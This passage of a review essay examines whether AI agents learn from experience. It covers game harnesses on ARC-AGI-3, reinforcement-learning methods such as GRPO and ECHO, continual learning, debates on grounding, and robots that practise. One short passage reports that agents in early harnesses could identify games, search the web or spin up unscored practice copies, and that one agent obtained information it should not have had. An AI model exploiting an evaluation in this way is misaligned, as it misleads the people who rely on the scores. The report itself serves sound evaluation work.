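| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

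The last two rows come from a later version of the software. The version with replay always did best, but by less than Rodionov expected. A better model often helped more than a better harness. Requiring GPT-5.5 to write a program without giving it the replay tools made it do slightly worse. At maximum effort, Sol finished every level with only a description in words, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and less than a third of the computation that the replay version needed.

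This makes Schema's advantage harder to interpret. Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in Zeng and colleagues' coding harness but 96.0% in Rodionov's words-only version, although both ran in Codex on the same games. Rodionov's software prompts the model to explain each failure and, if it has wasted many moves, to look for something it has missed. A few general prompts like these might therefore close much of the gap between Schema and its baseline. But Sol could still write temporary scripts in the words-only version, so its score there does not show that it could manage without code.

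*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, offers even less guidance. It gives ordinary coding agents a complete log of the game and a prompt of about 30 lines. The log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by an average of 18 points. Fable 5 reached 97.4%, counting the better of two runs for each game. In one game it wrote its own simulator, replayed the logged actions through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and revised a rule. PRO-LONG supplies no simulator or replay tool, so in this case the model built much of what Schema provides.

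Some developers also give the model control over parts of the harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model write reusable skills and refine its own prompt as it plays.

The critic's answer is therefore fair for weaker models but less so for the newest ones. Opus 4.8 gained about 41 points from Schema, and the ablations suggest that it used every part. Sol needed much less. Astra came close to a perfect score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games without coding tools, as long as the harness preserved its reasoning, though it still did much better in Schema on DiG-bench. People also contributed only a general method, much as scientists learn from others to keep a laboratory notebook and repeat old measurements. Schema contains no rules for any particular game, and the model supplied the hypotheses, experiments and repairs.

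Schema is also a better counterexample than EMPA to Javed's claim that no AI system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, because its model writes the concepts in its program during the game and then plans with them. Javed could reply that ideas such as keys and mirrors come from human text, and that the model only discovered that they applied. Either way, the weights stay the same, so none of these systems meets Sutton's demand that experience change the learner itself.

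### Public games and exact screens

No outside group appears to have published its own run of Schema. Fox and colleagues rescored runs from an earlier release, which checks the arithmetic but not the system. They and Rodionov also reached scores similar to Schema's on the same games with different software, and those results are better described as partial replications. Zeng and colleagues list several other groups working on similar systems, some of which cite Schema's earlier releases.

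All these ARC-AGI-3 scores come from public games. According to developers' stated dates, the training data for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sol ended after the three-game preview but before the full public set came out, so memorized solutions are unlikely to explain most of the results. A team could also tune its harness to the public games by watching it play them. DiG-bench offers some reassurance, since it came out in August 2026 and looks nothing like ARC-AGI-3, but Schema has played only the public games in DiG-bench too.

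Some evidence suggests that writing code helps on hidden games. The ARC-AGI-3 competition uses hidden games, and first place in its first milestone prize went to The Duck, a small open-source model that writes and runs Python as it plays (ARC Prize, 2026).

An agent that can run code also has more ways to cheat. Some of Rodionov's early harnesses leaked enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web or start an unscored second copy to practise on. He found one clear case of an agent getting information it should not have had, closed the gaps and discarded the affected results.

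The replay test works in games because screens consist of discrete cells or characters and the same action in the same situation has the same result. Most of the world lacks these features. With a camera or a noisy sensor, no two observations match exactly, so M would be full of mismatches even for a correct program, and the harness would stop after almost every move. Designers could allow some error, or use probabilities as PoE-World does, but then a model would have to tell noise from a mistaken rule, as in AutumnBench's random worlds. Rodionov expects that the value of programs and replay may differ in longer, noisier environments, but his experiments don't show whether it would be higher or lower.

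## Training by trial and reward, and whether the lessons last

In nearly all the experiments with games, the model's weights stayed fixed, and whatever it learned was kept in its context or in a file. Reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, changes the weights using the model's own attempts. It is the closest thing language models have to what Sutton asks for, although in its usual form it teaches them less about the world than one might expect.

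### From a score to a change in the weights

In one round of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same task, such as fixing a bug. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

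This is a policy-gradient method. One of the earliest, REINFORCE, follows a rule that Zhang and colleagues give in their survey of agentic RL:

change in weights ∝ (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − b) × ∇ log π(attemptᵢ | task), summed over i = 1 to N

N is the number of attempts and Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. The baseline b is roughly the expected reward, so the update favours an attempt only if its reward is higher than b. π is the policy, here the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. Pretraining uses the same kind of gradient, but in RL the model wrote the text itself, and each attempt has a multiplier, which can be negative.

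Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. It replaces Rᵢ − b with an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. Then μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

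Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Suppose the two successful attempts began by running the existing tests, which the model does a quarter of the time, and the six failures began by editing the code. The update makes the model more likely to start with the tests. It also makes any good idea in the six failures less likely, and only further groups of attempts can correct that.

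*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes a variant of GRPO used to train Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model for programming. A successful attempt stops raising a token's probability once it is 25% higher than when the model made the attempt, so a probability of 0.25 would rise to about 0.31 before the model tried again. The team also leaves out the division by σ, because it gives extra influence to tasks where nearly all the attempts had the same result. Without it, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

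If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. For a task that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups.

### What the update leaves out

An agent's attempt is a transcript in which its commands alternate with the environment's replies. The model processes all of it, but developers normally compute the loss only on the tokens the model generated. If a command returns "file not found", the error can influence the next command, and a good final score can make that next command more likely in future. But the update doesn't compare the error message with what the model predicted.

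Developers have practical reasons for masking the replies (leaving them out of the loss). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, warns that a model trained to predict a tool's output learns to make up the output instead of calling the tool. Masking has also worked better in tests with search engines. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better results when the loss excludes the retrieved text. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a small Llama model averaged 36.07 on seven sets of questions with masking and 34.53 without it.

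Standard RL therefore does not directly carry out the comparing step of the learning loop, which compares an observation with a prediction. It compares a score with the average score instead. In this respect it is much like "Sample, Simulate, Update", the model of people playing the Virtual Tools game, which changed its choice of tools but never its physics simulation. A score also carries little information. When a quarter of attempts succeed, learning whether a given attempt succeeded provides only 0.81 bits, however long the transcript.

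A model's forecasts might still improve as a side effect. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in *ECHO* (2026). They trained small models to do tasks in a computer terminal, then measured how well each model predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 recordings of a stronger model at work. GRPO raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but barely changed how well it predicted the output. However, the measure counts every token equally, including file names that don't affect the task, so it could miss an improvement in the few forecasts that matter.

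### Training on the results of actions

The main purpose of ECHO is to put the replies back into training. It adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(GRPO, on the model's commands) + λ × L(prediction, on the terminal's replies)

The second term is the ordinary next-token loss from pretraining, and λ sets its weight. The replies are already in the transcripts, so the method needs no extra attempts. The model can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, because a failed command still shows what the terminal does.

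| Starting model | Test | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 held-out tasks | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 held-out tasks | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Forecasts of the terminal's output also improved. On recordings of familiar kinds of task, the 14-billion-weight model's loss fell from 0.24 to 0.07, meaning the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from 79% to 93%. On one less familiar set, that probability rose from 68% to 73%. However, success on TerminalBench-2.0 barely improved for a third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations.

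Training on replies helped here but hurt the search agents, likely in part because a terminal's error message depends closely on the command, while the text of a retrieved document depends mostly on whoever wrote it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out that replies often contain product names, ID numbers and random strings, and that learning to predict these uses up training without improving decisions. It therefore gives less weight in its loss to tokens that are very hard for the model to predict. *Model What Matters* (2026) instead chooses which parts of a reply to learn from based on what the agent did next.

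The amount of this training also matters. Shrivastava and colleagues found that λ worked best between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. Kulveit and colleagues expected that a system in a closed loop would tend to make the world fit its predictions, and this collapse looks like an example. But the added loss does not directly reward choosing predictable commands, so the collapse may only mean that one kind of training damaged the other.

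A model can also learn from the results of its actions without any reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start with recordings of an expert. At each step of a recording, the model proposes several actions that the expert did not take, and the researchers carry them out and record what happens. If the expert booked a flight, for instance, the model might find out what the website does with an invalid date. They use the results in two ways:

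- In **implicit world modelling**, the model learns to predict the next state after each action, then learns to copy the expert.
- In **self-reflection**, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then learns to produce the explanation and the action.

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, success at an online shopping task rose from 47.3% with imitation to 58.6% with world modelling and 58.2% with self-reflection. On household tasks unlike those in training, it rose from 63.3% with imitation to 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection. In the shopping task, both methods did better with an eighth of the expert's recordings than imitation did with all of them. Models first trained with either method also scored higher after later RL than those first trained by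 imitation.

One comparison suggests that the explanations helped only when they drew on observed results. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate on the shopping task fell to 25.0%, well below that of plain imitation.

Meta's team trained Code World Model on results at a much larger scale, between pretraining and RL. Part of the data records what ordinary Python programs do as they run, and the model has to predict the values of the program's variables after each line. For example, if a function sets y = 1 and then adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, the model should predict 1, 1, 2 and finally 6. The team collected such records for more than 120 million functions.

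The team also gathered three million recordings of agents trying to fix bugs, and kept the failed attempts because it wanted to teach the model how the environment responds. The model learned to predict both the agents' commands and a random half of the environment's replies. During the later RL stage, the team masked the replies as usual.

Tests with a smaller, 8-billion-weight model show what each kind of data contributed. Adding program traces raised its score for predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9% but left its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, at about 18%. The traces evidently taught the model a lot about how Python runs without making it better at repairing software. Adding the agents' recordings raised the bug-fixing score to 22.1%. Other language models had produced those recordings, so they were passive data for the new model, whose own attempts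 came only in the later stages.

### Whether better forecasts are what helps

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that improve after training on results do so because they have a better world model. As part of the test, they gave some models the wrong results. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on simulated household tasks described in text. The model read the history and an action, then predicted the next observation. It received a reward for how closely the prediction matched, but none for completing tasks.

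In one version, the researchers replaced the true observation with one from a different moment in the data, so the model learned false information about what its actions did. In another, they decided the reward by coin flip.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
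| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

When the prompt listed the permitted actions, the model trained on wrong observations made much worse forecasts than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better habits. When the untrained model had the list, the environment could not carry out 63% of its actions, and the model spent a quarter of its steps going in circles. Coin-flip training cut these rates to 20% and 2%. It also roughly doubled how often the model, in its reasoning, proposed one action and then switched to another. Patel had cited a model changing its approach as evidence against Sutton, but here an uninformative reward made such changes more common.

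The study covers one small model family, and earlier work on mathematics by Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards often helped Qwen models but not others. The study also tested different methods from ECHO and Early Experience. But neither of those included a run with deliberately wrong results, so part of their gains could have the same cause. By contrast, in a Rubik's cube study that Che and colleagues cite, models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later RL. Training on results improves forecasts and usually improves performance, but it is not yet clear that the better forecasts cause the better performance.

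### New abilities or sharper old ones

RL can only reinforce something that the model has already tried. This raises the question of whether it teaches new abilities or makes a pretrained model use the ones it has more reliably. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts. Given n attempts with c successes, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

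where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models solved more problems than the pretrained models they started from when each had one attempt per problem (pass@1), but fewer when each had many. To see how this can happen, suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly draw out reasoning that the pretrained model could already produce.

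Two replies appeared the same year. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that a pretrained model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that RL does extend what models can do if an attempt counts only when both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that after much longer RL training on more varied tasks, a model solved some problems that its pretrained version failed on every attempt.

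The distinction between new and sharper abilities is also less clear for long tasks. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will finish the job about once in 1,250 tries. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, it will finish more than a third of the time. The model could already do every step before RL, but an observer would say that it had learned to do the job.

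Che and colleagues' experiment makes pass@k harder to use as evidence for either side. Their trained agents solved many more tasks within 64 attempts than the untrained model did, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for reasoning problems. But the largest increase came from training with coin-flip rewards. Pass@64 can evidently rise because an agent stops repeating itself, even if it has learned nothing about the tasks.

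Developers can work around the limit on what RL can reinforce. Of Code World Model's 12,600 software tasks, the model had never solved 5,700, despite at least 32 attempts at each. The team put the hidden tests in the prompt as a hint, which raised success on these tasks from zero to about 30%. They removed the hints later in training. This method only works if the developer knows what a correct solution looks like.

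### Where a lesson is kept after release

During RL, a model's weights can be revised very soon after an attempt. Meta's system sends out new weights every four training steps, and a model can receive them partway through an attempt, so it may finish a task with slightly different weights from those it started with. These updates stop after release, but an agent can still keep what it discovers in its context, in saved notes or code, or in the data for a future training run.

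The context keeps the most detail for the shortest time. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in 20 hours. The harness then has to delete or summarize something, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters later. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was low because the harness deleted things the model needed.

Notes and programs last longer, as Schema's rule about sliding on ice did. But the model has to recognize that something is worth saving, put it into words or code, and find it again when it is relevant. Notes also don't work well for skills made up of many small adjustments, such as judging which of a hundred failing tests to look at first.

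A future training run can store that kind of skill and pass one agent's discovery on to every copy. But this happens only after a delay, and detail is lost because developers choose which records to use and mix them with millions of others. If one client's accounting system has a quirk, developers have no reason to teach it to a general model, and the client might not want them to.

### Changing the weights during use

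The alternative is to let the weights keep changing. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a toy network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has correctly learned, with both weights at 1, that the input (1, 1) gives 2. It then trains on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that prediction, so training raises w₁ to 3, and the old input now gives 4. The network forgot the first example because it was training only on the second, even though weights of 3 and −1 would fit both.

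Developers prevent forgetting by rehearsal, mixing old data in with the new. When Meta's team trained Code World Model on program traces and recordings of agents, they kept 30% of the mix for earlier pretraining data. They found this essential for maintaining the model's performance on standard tests. During RL, a third of the training data was still rehearsal. A company can do this in a data centre, but an agent learning on the job would need to keep a sample of its past training data.

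In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried something close to Patel's idea of a model that requests its own fine-tuning. The model read a passage and wrote its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this material and used RL to reward it for material that improved its answers. Without the passage in its context, the model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But as it learned from more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. It also learned from text rather than from attempting actions.

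The last experiment in ECHO comes closer to what the critics want. Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8-billion-weight model and switched off the rewards. For another 100 training steps, the model kept acting in the terminal, and its weights changed only through the loss on predicting the replies to its own commands. It had been succeeding about 11% of the time on a set of Python tasks. After this training, its success rate rose by 10 percentage points on tasks of that kind that it had not practised. Its performance on the kind of task it had originally trained on fell by less than a point.

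These results have several limitations. The researchers report the best result during each run, which somewhat overstates the gains to expect in practice. For the harder sets of tasks, they had to discard attempts that contained malformed commands, because otherwise the model tended to learn about its own failures. On one set, success fell by 3.9 points. They suspect that the replies there gave less indication of what to do next, whereas a Python error often identifies the mistake. A hundred steps is also short compared with a working life.

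Sutton is more optimistic about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says it is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. The published work on continual backprop mostly addresses a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. The algorithm keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network always has some fresh ones. The published experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models, and they are a long way from Oak Lab's goal of a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

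### An era of experience or a schedule of updates

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that agents will have to generate their own data. As an early example, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

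Their agents would learn over longer periods than current ones. A chatbot usually deals with one short conversation at a time, while their proposed health assistant would follow someone's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the results. Its reward would come from measurements rather than a person's opinion of the answer. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback could change the combination. The agent would also plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its advice, and correct that model from experience. Javed made the same point to Sequoia Capital, saying that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves.

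ECHO and Early Experience supply a small part of this programme, since their agents learn to predict the results of their own actions. AlphaProof's reward was unusually reliable because a computer can check a formal proof. A reliable reward is much harder to find for health advice, because it is easy to raise a step count without getting fitter, and it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

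The opposing view is that none of this requires weights that change during use. When Huang pointed out that assistants already form memories about her, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." That is true, but it does not explain what she would lose because the weights stay fixed. A user may never notice that the model does not learn between retrainings if its context can hold everything relevant to a job, good notes carry facts from one job to the next, and developers retrain it every few months on what its copies have learned.

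This arrangement saves storage. A 32-billion-weight model takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a separately trained copy for each of a million users would take 64 million gigabytes. Developers could store much less by giving each user a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the main model unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight model this way, and their methods still beat imitation. But they trained one adapter for a set of tasks, which doesn't show whether developers could keep a million adapters up to date.

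Which side is right probably depends on the job. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people needed, with its weights fixed, so in-context learning is enough for an unfamiliar task that lasts a few hours. Silver and Sutton are thinking of learning over months or years, and short games provide little evidence about that. A fair test would follow two copies of a model through the same long job, one with notes and a long context and the other with changing weights, and give both new problems along the way. The copy with changing weights would have to do clearly better to justify changing them, because a model that changes every day soon differs from the one its developer tested before release.

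## Whether the loop needs a body

Critics who say that language models need bodies may mean that a learner has to act on something that responds, or that it has to act and receive the response through muscles and senses. Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguished being situated from having a tangible body. A model at a computer terminal meets only the first condition.

According to the psychology paper *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, concepts can get their meaning from a person's situation (which way their head is turned), from their particular body (whether they are left-handed), and from regularities in the environment (things fall downward). A coding agent has a situation, which is the set of files it is working on, and an environment with regularities, such as the rules of Python, but it has nothing comparable to a bodily trait such as left-handedness.

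### Words tied to things by trial and error

A dictionary defines words with other words, so someone who knew none of them could look words up forever without learning what any of them mean. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem for AI when he asked how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad argues that some words need direct grounding, in which the learner sorts things by trial and error and finds out which attempts were wrong. For example, a shopper who squeezes avocados and cuts them open at home gradually learns what a ripe one feels like, and can then easily attach the word "ripe" to that feeling. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions. Someone who has handled peaches can learn "nectarine" from the phrase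 "a peach with smooth skin". Harnad cites dictionary research suggesting that about 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define all the rest.

Harnad insists that direct grounding, a version of the learning loop, requires motor action as well as perception. A camera would not be enough, because the learner has to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. He concludes that language models have grounded nothing and that they "cheat" by recombining text from people who have. His *Language writ large* suggests that constraints built into language itself may explain some of the models' coherence.

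Harnad accepts that language models can already converse as well as people do. His theory therefore predicts no particular mistakes in their output, which makes it hard to test that way. It is also unclear why trial and error has to involve physical things. A coding agent might delete a configuration file, see the program crash, and learn which files to leave alone. It would have learned that category much as the shopper learned "ripe". Harnad could reply that words learned this way could never be combined to define "peach". He may be right, but an agent that repairs software seldom needs that definition.

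### Speakers with something to lose

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, ask for more than Harnad does. They take the enactive approach, which treats thinking and speaking as things that living bodies do to keep themselves going. They accuse enthusiasts for language models of assuming that a language is a complete object and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language has three features that the models lack:

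- **Embodiment.** A living body is always running down and has to act to survive. Acting uses energy, which makes the body hungry, so it has to act again.
- **Participation.** People speak as part of something they are doing together. A candidate at a job interview adjusts words, tone and manner to the occasion and to the interviewer.
- **Precariousness.** Things can go badly for the speaker, who might lose the job or give offence.

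Birhane and McGann think the simplest real use of language looks more like playing with a baby who cannot yet talk than like producing a grammatical sentence without a body. Putting a language model in a robot would not satisfy them unless something was at stake for the robot. Pezzulo and colleagues' argument about hunger, which draws on active inference, also implies that a body alone would not be enough.

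They conclude that language models are not linguistic agents in the way people are. They compare the models to an Airbus, which tells us little about how a hummingbird flies. The comparison is fair, but an Airbus can still fly, and a system with nothing to lose may likewise work out the rules of an unfamiliar game even if it uses language quite differently from a person.

### Could something think without senses?

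Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that not all thought depends on having had senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery. It could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. If nothing rules out such a being, thought does not require senses.

Chalmers argues mostly by looking for something that would rule out a pure thinker. Several theories tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all of them, and only the strong versions would do that. He finds the weak versions plausible, since the concept of red may well consist partly of a visual representation. But he sees little reason to say the same of the concept of two. He admits that his arguments are quick, and that researchers might yet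 discover a hidden feature of thought that connects it to sensing.

He also accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing". It would not know how to ride a bicycle, and it might understand space only as mathematics describes it.

A language model is close to a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, that can also read and write. Chalmers argues that a thinker able to read could learn about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most people do. He argues that a lack of senses is not a good reason to deny that language models think, but he does not claim that they do.

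However, training may not be able to produce every being that could exist. Chalmers's classic example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air and so never has to learn anything. Chalmers's account partly supports the critics on learning. A pure thinker that could not even observe its own thoughts could speculate about the outside world, but would struggle to find support for its guesses. A thinker that receives text can look for patterns in it and form theories about what produces them. His argument therefore weakens the case for requiring senses and muscles much more than the case for requiring some contact with the world.

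### Knowing about smells and movements

If having a body matters for some concepts, a model trained on text should capture those concepts less well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing how people and models rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

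The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same questions, then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, there was no evidence that the models fell short. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of those results came from GPT-4. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hands and arms.

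GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The models trained on images matched people better, especially on qualities that people associate with sight. How strongly people associate a quality with sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Some of the benefit extended to touch, perhaps because people can often see what something would feel like. But the newer models probably differed in many other ways, so the study cannot show that images caused the improvement.

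The ratings measure what a model knows about human experience, not whether it has any. When Xu and colleagues used the original wording of the survey on the senses and movement, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The weak results on movement might mean that this knowledge requires a body, or just that people seldom write down which muscles they use. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study by Wu and colleagues in which training on some of the human ratings brought the models' ratings of sensory and motor strength substantially closer to people's. That favours the second explanation, because the human ratings are only another kind of record, though the training may also have taught the models how people use the scale.

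Abstract words are more relevant to reasoning, and the evidence on them is mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, but with 21 language models. It found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts. But it also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life, so the models may hold some of this information without using it as people do. Qiu (2025) reports that predicting language alone can produce human-like concepts, which match both people's judgments and patterns of brain activity.

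### Balancing a pole by writing a program

In one of Carvalho and Nolfi's simulated tasks, the language model has to write a control strategy that moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. It first describes the strategy, then turns it into if-then rules and finally into Python code. Its prompt for each revision includes earlier programs and their scores, along with the last 20 steps of sensor readings and movements.

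The researchers changed how the task encodes its observations and actions, so that a memorized solution would fail. They also left out details such as the length of the pole. The table shows average scores over ten runs, out of a maximum of 500.

| Model | First program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 19 | 472 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 496 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 42 | 415 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 500 |
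| GPT-oss 120B | 246 | 500 |

In Qwen's best run, four successive programs scored 50, 116, 297 and 500. The first program reacted only to the pole's angle. The successful one gave priority to how fast the pole was turning.

On a harder task, swinging a pendulum upright, performance collapsed when the researchers removed all record of earlier attempts. It fell only moderately when they removed just the sensor readings, so the scores and old programs accounted for much of the record's benefit.

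These models had no muscles, and their only sensory input was a list of numbers. They still learned to control a simple body from the results of their own attempts, with their weights fixed. But they did this by designing a controller, as an engineer would, and an engineer can write software that balances a bicycle without being able to ride one. The tasks were also simple simulations, and Carvalho and Nolfi do not claim that the method would work for something like a humanoid robot.

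### Robots that practise

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of people operating robots. A robot trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrators, and small errors lead it into situations that the recordings never covered.

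*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that also learns from its own attempts. It builds on a Gemma model with four billion weights. Researchers at the company Physical Intelligence let the robot try a task, label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. An action's advantage is its reward plus the change in the value function's output, as in temporal difference learning but over many steps instead of one.

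The robot loses one point per step, and V is minus the number of steps still to go. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and has 400 steps left. Fifty steps later, the value function predicts 320 more. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot has saved 30 steps. A good movement can earn credit this way even in an attempt that fails, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

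The model then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is in use, the researchers give the model the positive label to prompt the better kind of movement.

The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, this training more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The comparison included a version of the model with the same pretraining that learned the task only from human demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. However, the training data included human corrections, so the robot's own practice does not account for all the gain.

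Other groups report similar improvements. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports average success on four real-robot tasks of 43.4% after imitation and 75.1% after RL. But a world model provided the feedback during RL, so the result does not show that physical practice caused the improvement.

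Robots can also share what they learn. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots, along with human interventions, to train one model that reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar method for 96 robots. A robot still has to get a skill from some body, but not necessarily its own, because robots of the same design can learn from one another's movements. This differs from the human case, where Javed had argued that copying Sutton's muscle movements would not give him Sutton's voice.

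### Borrowing a robot

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by putting coding agents in charge of real robots. People first helped the agents build tools to reset the scene and check whether an attempt had worked. The agents then read the logs, rewrote the control code or training method, and tried again without human help.

One task was to push a T-shaped block into position. Agents running on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 all solved it in simulation, but two of the three failed with a real robot, where friction and the robot's own movements varied from trial to trial. This is good evidence that a simulator can leave out something a learner needs, and that physical trials can reveal that it is missing.

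With a wider choice of methods, and with eight retries allowed, the agents reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would finish 99% of tasks within eight tries. The agents also wrote down what they had learned from inserting pins, and adding those notes to the instructions helped agents with a new task, inserting a graphics card.

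No agent had a body of its own. Each used a robot much as a chemist uses laboratory equipment, and the lessons went into code, notes and the weights of the robot's controller. Learning a physical skill therefore seems to require results from the physical world, but a language model that senses nothing directly can propose and revise the ideas.

### From motor skill to abstract reasoning

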